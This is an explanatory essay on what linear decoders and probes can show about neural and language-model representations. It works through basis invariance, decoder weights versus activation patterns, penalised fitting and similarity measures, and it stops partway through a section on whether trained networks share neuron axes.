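# Basis invariance of linear decoders, and what decoding controls show about neural representations

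## What a linear decoder reads from neural activity, and what people conclude from it

A linear decoder is a simple statistical model that predicts a variable, such as which picture an animal is looking at, from the activity of many neurons at once. Neuroscientists fit these decoders to recordings of single cells and to brain scans. Researchers who study artificial neural networks fit them to the activity of a network's units and call them linear probes, a name that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces to work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2017. Researchers in both fields use successful decoders to draw conclusions about what the brain or the network "represents", but they have long disputed how far the results support those conclusions.

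### Two neurons and a line

Suppose an experimenter records a number of neurons while an animal looks at a picture. The result is a list of activities, one per neuron. This list is the activation vector, and one can treat it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are neurons. In functional MRI the entries are voxels, small blocks of tissue in which the scanner measures blood oxygen. In an artificial network they are the units of a layer. A linear decoder multiplies each entry $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, sums the products and adds a constant:

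$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Nx_N + b$$

To choose between two classes, it outputs one label when the total is positive and the other when it is negative.

Suppose neuron A fires 10 spikes per second for cats and 6 for dogs, while neuron B fires 5 for both. On every trial, a shared fluctuation raises or lowers both rates by up to 4 spikes per second. Neuron A alone is unreliable, since either animal could produce a rate of 8. But the fluctuation cancels in A − B, which is always 5 for cats and 1 for dogs. On a plot of A against B, the trials for each animal fall along a diagonal line, and the line A − B = 3 separates the two groups perfectly.

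Here the decoder gives neurons A and B weights of equal size and opposite sign, although B's firing alone carries no information about the animal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) use a similar picture with two voxels in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* to warn against treating decoder weights as a map of where the information is.

The same trials can be plotted on different axes. Plotting them by A and B uses the neuron basis, which has one axis per neuron. Plotting them by A − B and A + B uses another basis and loses no information, because A and B can be recovered from their difference and sum. Such a reversible change of coordinates is an invertible linear map. A decoder fitted in the new coordinates separates cats from dogs exactly as well. The same is true of any invertible linear map, as derived in the next section, so decoding accuracy cannot show which axes, if any, are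 the units of the code. A basis is privileged only if the system's structure or training makes it special, so that rotating away from it changes something measurable.

Decoders became popular partly because many variables have a distributed code, in which a pattern over many neurons carries the variable and no single neuron does. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) gives the example of a 2001 study in which James Haxby and colleagues found information about faces in the visual cortex even after they left the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex known for its response to faces, out of the analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result in the prefrontal cortex, where task variables remained decodable after experimenters excluded the neurons that were individually selective for them.

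The experimenter fits the weights on a training set of trials and measures accuracy on a separate test set, because a decoder with hundreds of weights can fit its training trials well even if the activity contains no information. Many experimenters also refit the decoder to shuffled labels to measure chance accuracy. The meaning of a good test score depends on how the test set differs from the training set. If the experiment uses one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, Kriegeskorte and Douglas expect a decoder to work on new recordings from the retina as well as from high-level visual areas, since the two photographs evoke different responses in both. Showing that a region separates the two categories requires testing the decoder on cats and dogs that were not in the training set. Adding more photographs is not enough if the same ones appear in both sets.

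### Why the decoder is linear

To a first approximation, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. A single downstream neuron with suitable connections could therefore recover whatever a linear decoder can. Neuroscientists call such information "explicit", and *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) ties the term to readout in a single step.

The other reason is that a linear decoder does little computation of its own. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that when a probe is flexible enough to approximate any function, a positive result may come from the probe's power rather than from the activity under study. The retina's output, for example, contains the information needed to identify an object, and a sufficiently complicated decoder could extract it, as the rest of the visual system does. Successful decoding would therefore reveal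 very little about the retina.

Linearity is still only a rough proxy for what neurons can compute. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that it is too strict in one respect, because single neurons can compute some nonlinear functions, and too loose in another, because connections in the brain are sparse. A cell that receives input from neuron A but not from neuron B cannot compute A − B, even if the experimenter's decoder can. A rotation that doesn't affect the decoder may therefore greatly change what cells in the brain can compute.

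### Four claims behind one result

Someone who reports a successful decoder may have any of four claims in mind.

The weakest conclusion people draw from decoding is that information is *present*, meaning that the activity depends statistically on the variable. For example, the retina responds differently to two different photographs, so its activity contains information about which one is shown. For language models, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) cites work that decodes a text's language from a model's internal activity. Successful decoding on test data shows that the information is present, but it can also be present when decoding fails. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study of macaque face areas in which decoding from brain scans found no trace of face identity in the anterior patches, although recordings from single neurons there show it strongly.

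A claim about *format* adds that a particular kind of reader could extract the information. Object identity is present in both the retina and the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, but it is linearly decodable only from the latter. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted linear and shallow nonlinear probes to the same language model activations to predict the positions of objects. If the nonlinear probes had performed clearly better, that would have suggested a nonlinear code.

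A *basis* claim is a claim that certain axes are special. The old hypothesis that the brain has "gnostic cells", single neurons that each stand for one object, is a basis claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes one about language models. It finds that individual neurons in the models' multilayer-perceptron layers are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few learned directions. Decoding accuracy is not evidence for or against either claim.

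Finally, *use* means that the system relies on the information. The classic case is the middle temporal area (MT) of the monkey brain, where many neurons prefer a direction of motion. When experimenters electrically stimulated neurons with a given preference, the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a language-model study, shows that what a probe decodes can differ from what the model uses. It split a linear probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features, then deleted sets of features and observed the model's behaviour. The features that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones that affected behaviour. Deleting features chosen partly by how they activate flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as deleting those chosen by direction alone.

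Knowing whether one of these claims is true can leave the others open, so they don't build on one another in a fixed order. A rat's brain might represent the texture of a maze's walls in a readable format without ever using that information to guide behavior. Conversely, Baker and colleagues point to the frog. Researchers have known for decades that activity in its optic tectum drives prey capture, but they still argue about the content and format of that activity.

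### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use different distinctions. In their running example, a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The ripeness of the apple is $s$, the neural response is $r$, and anything else that varies, such as colour, is $n$. Entropy $H$ measures the uncertainty about a variable, and mutual information $I$ measures how much learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given".

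| Dimension | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | $I(s;r)/H(s)$ | How well one can infer ripeness from the response |
| Specificity | $I(s;r)/H(r)$ | How much of the response's variability ripeness explains |
| Invariance | $1 - I(n;r \mid s)/H(r \mid s)$ | Whether the response ignores colour once ripeness is fixed |
| Functionality | Causal, with no single formula | Whether the decision to eat depends on the response |

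Sensitivity corresponds to the presence of information in the response, and functionality to its use. Decoding accuracy gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, because a decoder that is too simple or has too little data may miss some of the information. Better decoding of ripeness than of colour therefore does not prove that the response carries more information about ripeness.

Specificity and invariance concern what else drives the response, which the four claims leave out. Overlooking these other variables is a common mistake. If all the red apples in an experiment are ripe and all the green ones unripe, a decoder can read ripeness very accurately from neurons that respond only to colour. Experimenters can avoid this by varying colour and ripeness separately, or by measuring sensitivity to ripeness among apples of one colour.

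This scheme has no separate dimension for format or basis because mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of $r$, linear or not. It therefore doesn't depend on how the response arranges its information. Mutual information also cannot increase along a chain of processing stages, so the inferotemporal cortex cannot carry more information about object identity than the retina, even though linear decoding works far better in the inferotemporal cortex. Format enters only through the choice of decoder. Pohl and colleagues accordingly distinguish two purposes for decoders. A researcher who wants a statistical tool for estimating sensitivity has reason to use a powerful decoder, while one who wants to model how the brain itself reads the response restricts the choice, usually to linear decoders.

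### The decoder's dictum

The second attitude underlies what Ritchie and colleagues call the decoder's dictum: if one can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They found the idea in much of the literature, though seldom with an argument attached, and reconstructed one:

1. Decoding reveals information latent in neural activity.
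2. If a population of neurons encodes something, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about what causes it, in a format suited to use.
4. Linear classifiers are biologically plausible, and similar enough to the brain's own decoding to stand in for it.
5. So successful decoding is good evidence that the activity represents the decoded information.

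They dispute the similarity between the classifier and the brain. They observe that everyone in the field would reject a dictum for nonlinear classifiers, because these can extract information that the brain could not exploit. Linear classifiers are supposed to be the cautious alternative, but a method can be biologically plausible and still be "informationally greedy", meaning it will use nearly any difference between the conditions that helps it tell them apart.

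Evidence against inferring representation from decodability comes from brain areas that neuroscientists already understand well. Brain-scan decoders recover the orientation of a striped pattern from the primary visual cortex (V1), which does code orientation. But a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that do the coding, so the decoder may depend on uneven sampling of the columns, a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. Another study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from the human counterpart of MT, the area specialised for motion. So even the highest decoding accuracy doesn't show that a region is the one that represents the variable.

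Linking decoding to behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues do not think a correlation between the two is enough, because a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without being the source of it. They ask for a psychological model of how the brain turns the activity into behaviour. In two studies they cite, people categorised objects faster when the brain's response was further from the decoder's boundary, as a standard model of perceptual decisions predicts.

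Much of this evidence concerns brain scans, where the stray signals partly reflect how the scanner samples tissue. It is weaker against decoding results from single-neuron recordings, and weaker still against those from artificial networks, whose activations researchers can read exactly. The central objection applies in all three cases, however, because fitting a decoder's weights to labels does nothing to make them resemble the system's actual connections.

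Kriegeskorte and Douglas interpret decoding more permissively, though their claim is weaker than the dictum. They take successful decoding to show that information is present in a format the decoder can exploit. Calling the activity a representation adds the claim that it serves to convey the information to other regions, and they agree with Ritchie and colleagues that researchers make this claim too easily. But Ritchie and colleagues deny that decoding shows even that the brain could use the information, whereas Kriegeskorte and Douglas think linear decodability indicates that a downstream neuron could read it out, provided that the neuron receives enough of the pattern. Whether any neuron does depends on anatomy.

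### Observing and intervening

Improving a decoder cannot show whether the brain uses the decoded information, because a decoder only detects correlations. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf notes that classifiers have no built-in causal direction, and mentions a study that decoded reinforcement from 30% of all voxels in the brain. Few would conclude that all of those voxels have the function of processing reward.

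Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the point systematically for language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using a hierarchy of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If a model refuses some requests, observational evidence can show that activations at some layer predict refusal. This supports only the claim that refusal is decodable there, since an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. Interventional evidence comes from replacing the activations and checking whether the refusal rate changes. It is harder still to establish a counterfactual, such as whether a given change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. Claims about presence and format need only observational evidence, while claims about use need interventional evidence. Claims about special axes can draw on either.

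Researchers often word their conclusions more strongly than decoding results support. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That figure depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which many authors use loosely, so it reflects ambiguous wording more than error.

Interventions can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues recount that suddenly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect overstates the region's own contribution to song.

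## Why linear decoding cannot single out a basis

A linear decoder loses nothing when an experimenter re-expresses the activity in other coordinates, because a matching change in the weights cancels the change in the activity. Write $h$ for the activation vector and $w$ for the list of weights. Leaving out the constant, which plays no part here, the prediction is $w^\top h$, the weighted sum of the activities. Now suppose that an invertible matrix $A$ turns every $h$ into $Ah$. The weights that go with the new coordinates are $A^{-\top}w$, the transpose of the inverse of $A$ applied to $w$:

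$$(A^{-\top}w)^\top(Ah) = w^\top A^{-1}Ah = w^\top h$$

The two decoders agree on every trial, so they make the same errors. Because $A$ is invertible, each decoder in the new coordinates has a counterpart in the old ones. The best decoder in one basis therefore performs exactly as well as the best decoder in any other.

More flexible decoders usually can't single out a basis either. A small neural network used as a decoder starts with a linear layer, which can absorb $A^{-1}$ just as the linear decoder's weights did. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* identifies which families of decoders perform equally well in all coordinates, including shifted ones. Among families with a limited number of adjustable coefficients that enter linearly, these are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear decoders are degree 1. Quadratic decoders, which also use products of pairs of activities, are just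 as uninformative about the basis.

### When a network absorbs the change

The rest of a network can compensate in the same way as the experimenter's decoder. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the simplest case, a network with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and no nonlinearity between them. If a rotation $O$ acts on the middle layer, the second layer can undo it:

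$$W_2O^{-1}\,O\,W_1x = W_2W_1x$$

The output for every input $x$ stays the same, but each unit in the middle layer now carries a mixture of what several units carried before.

Most networks are nonlinear, but their last hidden layer usually feeds the output through a linear map, so the argument applies there. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied an invertible map to the last hidden layer of two trained image classifiers and the map's inverse to the final weights. Predictions on the test images stayed the same, and the output scores moved only by rounding error. However, the relations among the activation vectors changed. In the network trained on handwritten digits, the cosine similarity of two activation vectors, which measures how closely their directions agree, shifted by 0.13 on average.

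Each image's ten nearest neighbours changed too. The overlap between the old and new lists, measured as shared neighbours divided by distinct neighbours across both lists, averaged 0.72. Two lists of ten with that overlap share more than eight neighbours, so roughly 16% were replaced, rather than the 28% or so that Cain infers.

Conversely, suppose that two networks have last hidden layers of the same width and produce identical output scores for every input. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves that a single invertible linear map then relates the two layers, provided that neither has redundant dimensions. Behaviour thus determines this layer only up to an invertible linear map. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that no amount of training data for the task narrows this down, so something else about training has to select the coordinates. One candidate is weight decay, a penalty on large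 weights.

### Two variables in three bases

A small example shows what does and does not depend on the basis. Two variables, $a$ and $b$, each take the value 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. Two neurons encode them without noise, and each neuron's activity is measured as a deviation from its resting rate. In the first version, the two activities are $a$ and $b$. In the second, they are $a+b$ and $b$. The third rotates the first version by 45 degrees, which makes them $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt2$.

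| | Neurons carry $a$ and $b$ | Neurons carry $a+b$ and $b$ | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=1$ | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| $a=1,\ b=-1$ | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| $a=-1,\ b=1$ | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| $a=-1,\ b=-1$ | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Weights that decode $a$ | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Accuracy of the decoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
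| Accuracy of the best single neuron | 100% | 75% | 75% |

The weights in the second column follow from the formula. They subtract the second neuron's activity from the first's, which leaves $(a+b)-b=a$. In that version no neuron is devoted to $a$, and the first neuron's activity is zero whenever $a$ and $b$ differ. In the rotated version both neurons mix $a$ and $b$. The decoder is right every time in all three versions, so an experimenter cannot tell from its accuracy which kind of population produced the data. The last row differs between versions, but it comes from a separate analysis that examines neurons one at a time.

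The example also shows what linear decoding can establish. Suppose a third variable is 1 when $a$ and $b$ match and −1 when they don't. All three populations contain this variable, but no weighted sum plus a constant gets more than three of the four combinations right in any of them. Linear decodability is therefore a property of format that doesn't depend on the basis, so a decoder can support a claim about format but not about axes.

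### Fitting methods that depend on the coordinates

The derivation applies to the best possible decoder. In practice, experimenters estimate the weights from a limited number of trials, and some estimation methods favour certain weights over others.

Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the training trials. An invertible linear map of the neural responses does not change which predictions a linear decoder can make, and the error depends only on those predictions, so the fitted decoder makes the same predictions in every basis. This result assumes more trials than neurons. With fewer trials, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and software usually returns the shortest one, which depends on the coordinates.

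To keep the decoder from fitting noise, ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is the squared length (norm) of the weight vector. Rotations preserve lengths, so they don't affect ridge. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, point out that shifting or rotating the activity leaves a ridge decoder's accuracy unchanged, as long as the decoder includes a constant term. Other invertible maps can change its accuracy. In the example, the norm of the weights for $a$ rises from 1 to $\sqrt2$ when the first neuron carries $a+b$, so ridge penalises the same solution more heavily.

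The lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Reordering the neurons or flipping their signs doesn't change this penalty, but rotating the neural activity space generally does.

| Method | Penalty on | Size in the three versions | Predictions survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | nothing | – | every invertible linear map |
| Ridge | norm of the weights (squared) | 1, 1.41, 1 | rotations and reflections |
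| Lasso | sum of absolute weights | 1, 2, 1.41 | reordering and sign flips only |

With a penalty equal to the variance of $a$, ridge regression predicts $0.5a$ in both the first version and the rotated one, but $0.4a+0.2b$ in the version with $a+b$. The sign is still always right, but when $a$ and $b$ differ, the prediction is only 0.2 away from zero, so a little noise can flip it. An experimenter who compared test accuracies could then find a difference between two bases that hold the same information, purely because of the penalty.

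Many researchers complicate this further by first standardising the data, dividing each neuron's or unit's activity by its standard deviation. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, do so before fitting penalised probes to language models, to stop a few highly variable dimensions from dominating. Standardising cancels any rescaling of individual axes. But a rotation mixes axes with different variances, so standardising afterwards gives different data. A ridge decoder with standardised inputs is therefore not invariant to rotations in general.

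The ridge penalty has a physical counterpart. If each neuron adds independent noise of the same size to its signal, the noise in the decoder's output is proportional to the norm of the weights. Reading $a$ from a brain whose neurons carried $a+b$ and $b$ would then be 1.41 times as noisy as reading it from one whose neurons carried $a$ and $b$. This is consistent with the derivation, which transforms a single set of recordings, including the noise. Here each brain adds its own noise after the mixing, so the two sets of recordings are not the same data in different bases.

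Finding an accurate sparse decoder with the lasso in the neuron basis does not by itself provide evidence about axes, because the same data might support an equally good sparse decoder in other bases. It would be more informative to compare the lasso's accuracy in the neuron basis with its accuracy after many random rotations of the data. Even that comparison would mostly show whether information about the decoded variable is concentrated in a few neurons.

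### Decoder weights are not activity patterns

As the cats and dogs example showed, a decoder's weights do not reliably indicate where the information is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe the general problem and a correction for it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

Their first example has two measurement channels. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, so $x_1 = s + d$. Channel 2 picks up only the distractor, so $x_2 = d$. The weights (1, −1) recover $s$ exactly because the second weight subtracts the distractor. A surgeon who took that weight as a sign of brain function at channel 2 would operate in the wrong place.

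A decoder can even give an uninformative channel the larger weight. In another of their examples, the correlation with the class label is 0.83 for channel 1 and 0.04 for channel 2. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the optimal decoder can raise the correlation to 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish an *extraction filter*, the weights that pull a signal out of the data, from an *activation pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. To get the pattern $p$ from the weights of a single decoder, one multiplies them by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the channels and divides by the variance of the decoder's output:

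$$p = \frac{\Sigma w}{\operatorname{var}(w^\top h)}$$

Each entry of $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output. In the heartbeat example, channel 1 covaries with the recovered signal and channel 2 doesn't, which gives the correct pattern, (1, 0).

Weights and patterns also transform differently under a change of basis. When $h$ becomes $Ah$, the covariance matrix becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$ and the weights become $A^{-\top}w$. In their product, $A^\top$ and $A^{-\top}$ cancel, so the new pattern is $Ap$, and the pattern transforms as activity does. In the first version of the two-variable example, the weights and the pattern for $a$ are both (1, 0). When the first neuron carries $a+b$, the pattern is still (1, 0), because raising $a$ raises only the first neuron, but the weights are (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the pattern. A rotation doesn't reveal this difference,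 because it turns the weights and the pattern by the same amount.

To test the correction, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in a grid, with a weak signal, a strong distractor that overlapped with it in one corner, and random noise. They fitted three kinds of logistic regression to 100 simulated datasets. The weights correlated with the signal's true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. After the correction, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The raw weights were also sizeable in a corner of the grid where there was no signal. A significance test would not have ruled these weights out, because they were consistent across datasets.

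Each channel's covariance with the class label, which requires no decoder, did just as well as the transformed weights. Haufe and colleagues show that the two are the same for least squares. The decoder's benefit is that it measures how well the channels jointly predict the label.

Brain-imaging researchers still use the transformation. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to classifiers whose inputs are connections between brain regions, before interpreting any connection as important.

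The same gap between weights and patterns appears in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning and copied each into a run where the model had to answer at once. They then trained linear probes to predict which copied states would lead to the right answer. Across 150 probes, the pattern was almost identical to the difference between the average states of the two classes, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights pointed in a very different direction, with median cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 in the two models (angles of about 73 and 77 degrees). They therefore built the directions for their later interventions from class averages rather than probe weights.

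Those angles are specific to the model's own coordinates. In coordinates where all dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the weights and pattern would point the same way, because multiplying by the covariance matrix would only rescale the weights. But no change of coordinates turns weights into a description of activity, and this distinction matters to anyone who wants to add a decoded direction to a network's activity or ask which neurons respond to a variable.

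If the decoder extracts the signal poorly, its output includes leftover noise, and channels that carry only noise will show up in the pattern the transformation produces. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise interpreting a pattern only together with the decoder's accuracy. The pattern also cannot separate two brain processes that always occur together. Because the pattern changes with the coordinates, it describes how the recorded channels respond to the variable but does not show that those channels are the units of the code.

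### Several readout directions for one variable

In a fixed basis, several different weight vectors may decode a variable equally well, which is easy to confuse with the freedom to choose a basis. If we add a third neuron to the example that always copies the first, the population carries $a$, $b$ and $a$ again, and the weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) all give $a$ exactly. These are different readout directions in the same axes. The activity never varies along the direction in which the two copies differ, so the data do not constrain the weights along it. Storing a variable twice also complicates experiments that delete decoded information.

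Real data rarely contain perfect copies, but near-redundancy has similar effects. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine between the two least similar weight vectors was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other. For the patterns it was 0.99. The exact weights therefore depend partly on which questions were used for training, and so would any interpretation of them.

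A decoder can also keep working when the activity it was trained on changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones containing the same alarming words. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, one fine-tuned on another model's reasoning and the other tuned to follow instructions. In the successors, the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUC, the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one, started at about 0.9 and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

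Part of the explanation is that a probe's score depends only on the component of activity along its weights, so movement at right angles to them does not change the score. If the two classes were round clouds of equal size, turning the direction between them by an angle $\theta$ would leave the old probe with a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation. For the models fine-tuned on reasoning, this predicts that the probes would keep 82% to 86%. They kept 88% to 98%, which fits the idea that some of the rotation did not affect their scores. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory, and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent pattern. The main result is still that a decoder's continued success should not be taken as evidence that the underlying activity has stayed the same.

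The measured size of such a rotation also depends on the choice of coordinates. Tsatsos divided each dimension by its standard deviation in the base model before comparing directions. Without that step, a few dimensions with very large values dominated the cosine between the old and new directions, which ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within a single model family depending on which requests were in the training set.

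### Different coding schemes that predict each other

Researchers often reverse the direction of decoding by describing each stimulus as a list of features and predicting brain activity from the list. Features from one coding scheme can predict activity in a brain region that uses another, so successful predictions for new stimuli do not establish that the region encodes those features.

Every number from 0 to 99,999 can be written with five decimal digits or 17 binary digits. A simulation treated the binary digits as the activity of 17 voxels and used linear regression, trained on 90% of the numbers, to predict each voxel from the five decimal digits. For a new number, the predicted pattern was on average closer to that number's true pattern than to 70% of the patterns in the test set, where chance is 50%. The decimal features therefore "decode" the activity even though it is binary by construction.

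The first decimal digit predicts the first binary digit well because both depend on the number's size. The first binary digit is 1 for numbers from 65,536 upwards, so errors occur only for numbers in the sixty thousands. Other binary digits are much harder to predict. The last one, for example, depends on whether the number is odd, which no weighted sum of decimal digits can express.

Mistaking a binary code for a decimal one differs from choosing between equivalent bases, because no linear map converts decimal digits into binary ones, and the decimal model's predictions are far from perfect. With better data, an experimenter could also fit a binary model, see that it predicts the activity perfectly, and reject the decimal one. Comparing best linear fits cannot distinguish two bases related by an invertible linear map, because both fit equally well. In real experiments, the true scheme may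 not be among the candidates, and then the best-fitting feature set is only the best of those tried.

### Similarity measures and tuning curves

Researchers can also compare entire populations instead of decoding one variable, for example to test whether an artificial network represents images as the visual cortex does. Most similarity measures are designed to ignore the choice of axes, because there is no natural way to pair up the neurons of two systems. A high score on such a measure therefore cannot show that two systems share a basis.

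Harvey and colleagues derive an exact link between decoding and several popular measures of representational similarity. They assign each stimulus a random target value, find the best linear decoder of the targets in each system, and measure how well the two sets of predictions agree. Averaged over many random targets, this agreement equals the similarity measures, which differ only in how they penalise the decoder weights. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) corresponds to decoders without a ridge penalty and is unchanged by any invertible linear map. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) corresponds to decoders with a penalty on the norm of the weights and is unchanged only by rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling.

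In the two-variable example, the rotated population scores 1 on both CCA and CKA when compared with the population that carries $a$ and $b$. The population that carries $a+b$ and $b$ also scores 1 on CCA, but only 0.80 on CKA. A CKA score below 1 can therefore reflect a stretching of the space without removing any information a linear decoder could use. Two systems can also score 1 even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

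Harvey and colleagues also examine the Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of responses to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. After suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the optimal decoders of the two systems agree on average. The reverse does not generally hold, so Procrustes is the stricter test, but it is also unaffected by rotations.

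The same asymmetry appears in tuning curves, which plot a neuron's average response against a stimulus property such as the orientation of an edge. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain how tuning curves relate to a population's geometry, meaning the distances between its responses to all pairs of stimuli. The tuning curves determine these distances, but different sets of curves can produce the same distances, because rotating all the responses together preserves every distance while giving each neuron a new curve that mixes the old ones. A population with neat, bell-shaped curves for orientation can therefore have the same geometry as one whose curves look irregular.

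If the noise is equally strong in all directions and doesn't depend on the stimulus, the geometry is enough to work out how well a decoder can tell any stimuli apart, but not how the information is spread across neurons. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that the same distances could come from a few selective neurons or from weak contributions by many. Supporting a claim about special axes requires knowing how the information is spread, which can't be learned from linear decoding or from comparing distances.

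### What makes some axes special

Bases are equivalent only if everything downstream is linear and the system needs the same resources to use every coordinate. Real brains and networks violate both conditions, and each violation could make some axes privileged.

Elementwise nonlinearities are the clearest case in which the basis matters. Many artificial networks apply a function called ReLU to each unit separately, replacing negative values with zero. ReLU turns the activation vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The next layer therefore can't recover the original output by undoing the rotation. It can still undo a reordering of the units or the multiplication of a unit by a positive number. In an image classifier with nonlinearities, Brown and colleagues found that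 even retraining the later layers could not make up for random rotations of earlier ones.

In a purely linear part of a network, weight decay can narrow the choice to coordinates that differ only by a rotation, but it cannot choose among them. A penalty on squared weights rules out many stretched versions of a representation, since these require larger weights somewhere. However, the sum of squared weights stays the same if one layer rotates its output and the next layer rotates it back.

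Sparsity can distinguish between rotations if the variables are themselves sparse. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are each zero 90% of the time, independently, and take varied values otherwise. Neurons that carry them separately are each silent 90% of the time. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both neurons respond whenever either variable is nonzero, which is 19% of the time. Pressure to keep few neurons active would therefore favour the unmixed axes. If the variables are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped) with equal variance, this pressure doesn't favour any rotation, because every rotation is statistically the same.

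Firing rates cannot be negative, and Kriegeskorte and Wei add that each spike uses energy and that neurons cannot fire at arbitrarily high rates. Suppose two neurons have rates that vary independently and evenly between 0 and 10 spikes per second. Together they average 10 spikes per second. Rotating by 45 degrees gives one neuron a rate between −7.1 and 7.1, so it needs a baseline of 7.1 to avoid negative rates. The pair then averages 14.1 spikes per second, and each neuron sometimes has to reach 14.1. A decoder fitted by least squares would perform equally well on both pairs, even though the second uses 41% more spikes to carry the same information.

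## Tests of whether individual neurons are special axes

Nonlinearities and energy use could make the neuron basis privileged, but only measurements can show whether they do in a given brain or network. In most tests, researchers compute a statistic that depends on the choice of axes, first on the recorded activity and then on randomly rotated copies of it. Rotations preserve every distance between activation vectors and, as derived above, everything that can be linearly decoded, so a difference between the two results must come from the axes.

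In the two-variable example, suppose two networks each have one neuron for $a$ and one for $b$, in an unknown order. Pairing each neuron with its best match gives an average correlation of 1. Rotating the first network's activity by 45 degrees turns its neurons into $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and the best pairing averages only 0.71. The drop is much larger in bigger populations. With 1,000 neurons that carry independent signals, the correlation between a randomly rotated neuron and any given original neuron is typically about 0.03, positive or negative.

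### Do trained networks share axes?

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, built a test around this kind of pairing. For two networks with $N$ neurons each, their score is

$$s(X,Y)=\max_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{corr}\big(x_i,\,y_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Here $x_i$ lists the responses of neuron $i$ to a set of images, and $\pi$ pairs the neurons one to one. When the networks differ in size, each neuron can divide its weight among several partners, but every neuron in a network must receive the same total. Without that limit, a large network would look similar to almost anything. Suppose X and Y have uncorrelated neurons, and a larger network Z contains copies of both sets. If each neuron were matched to its most similar partner, X and Y would both match Z perfectly, whereas the soft matching score is 0.5 for each.

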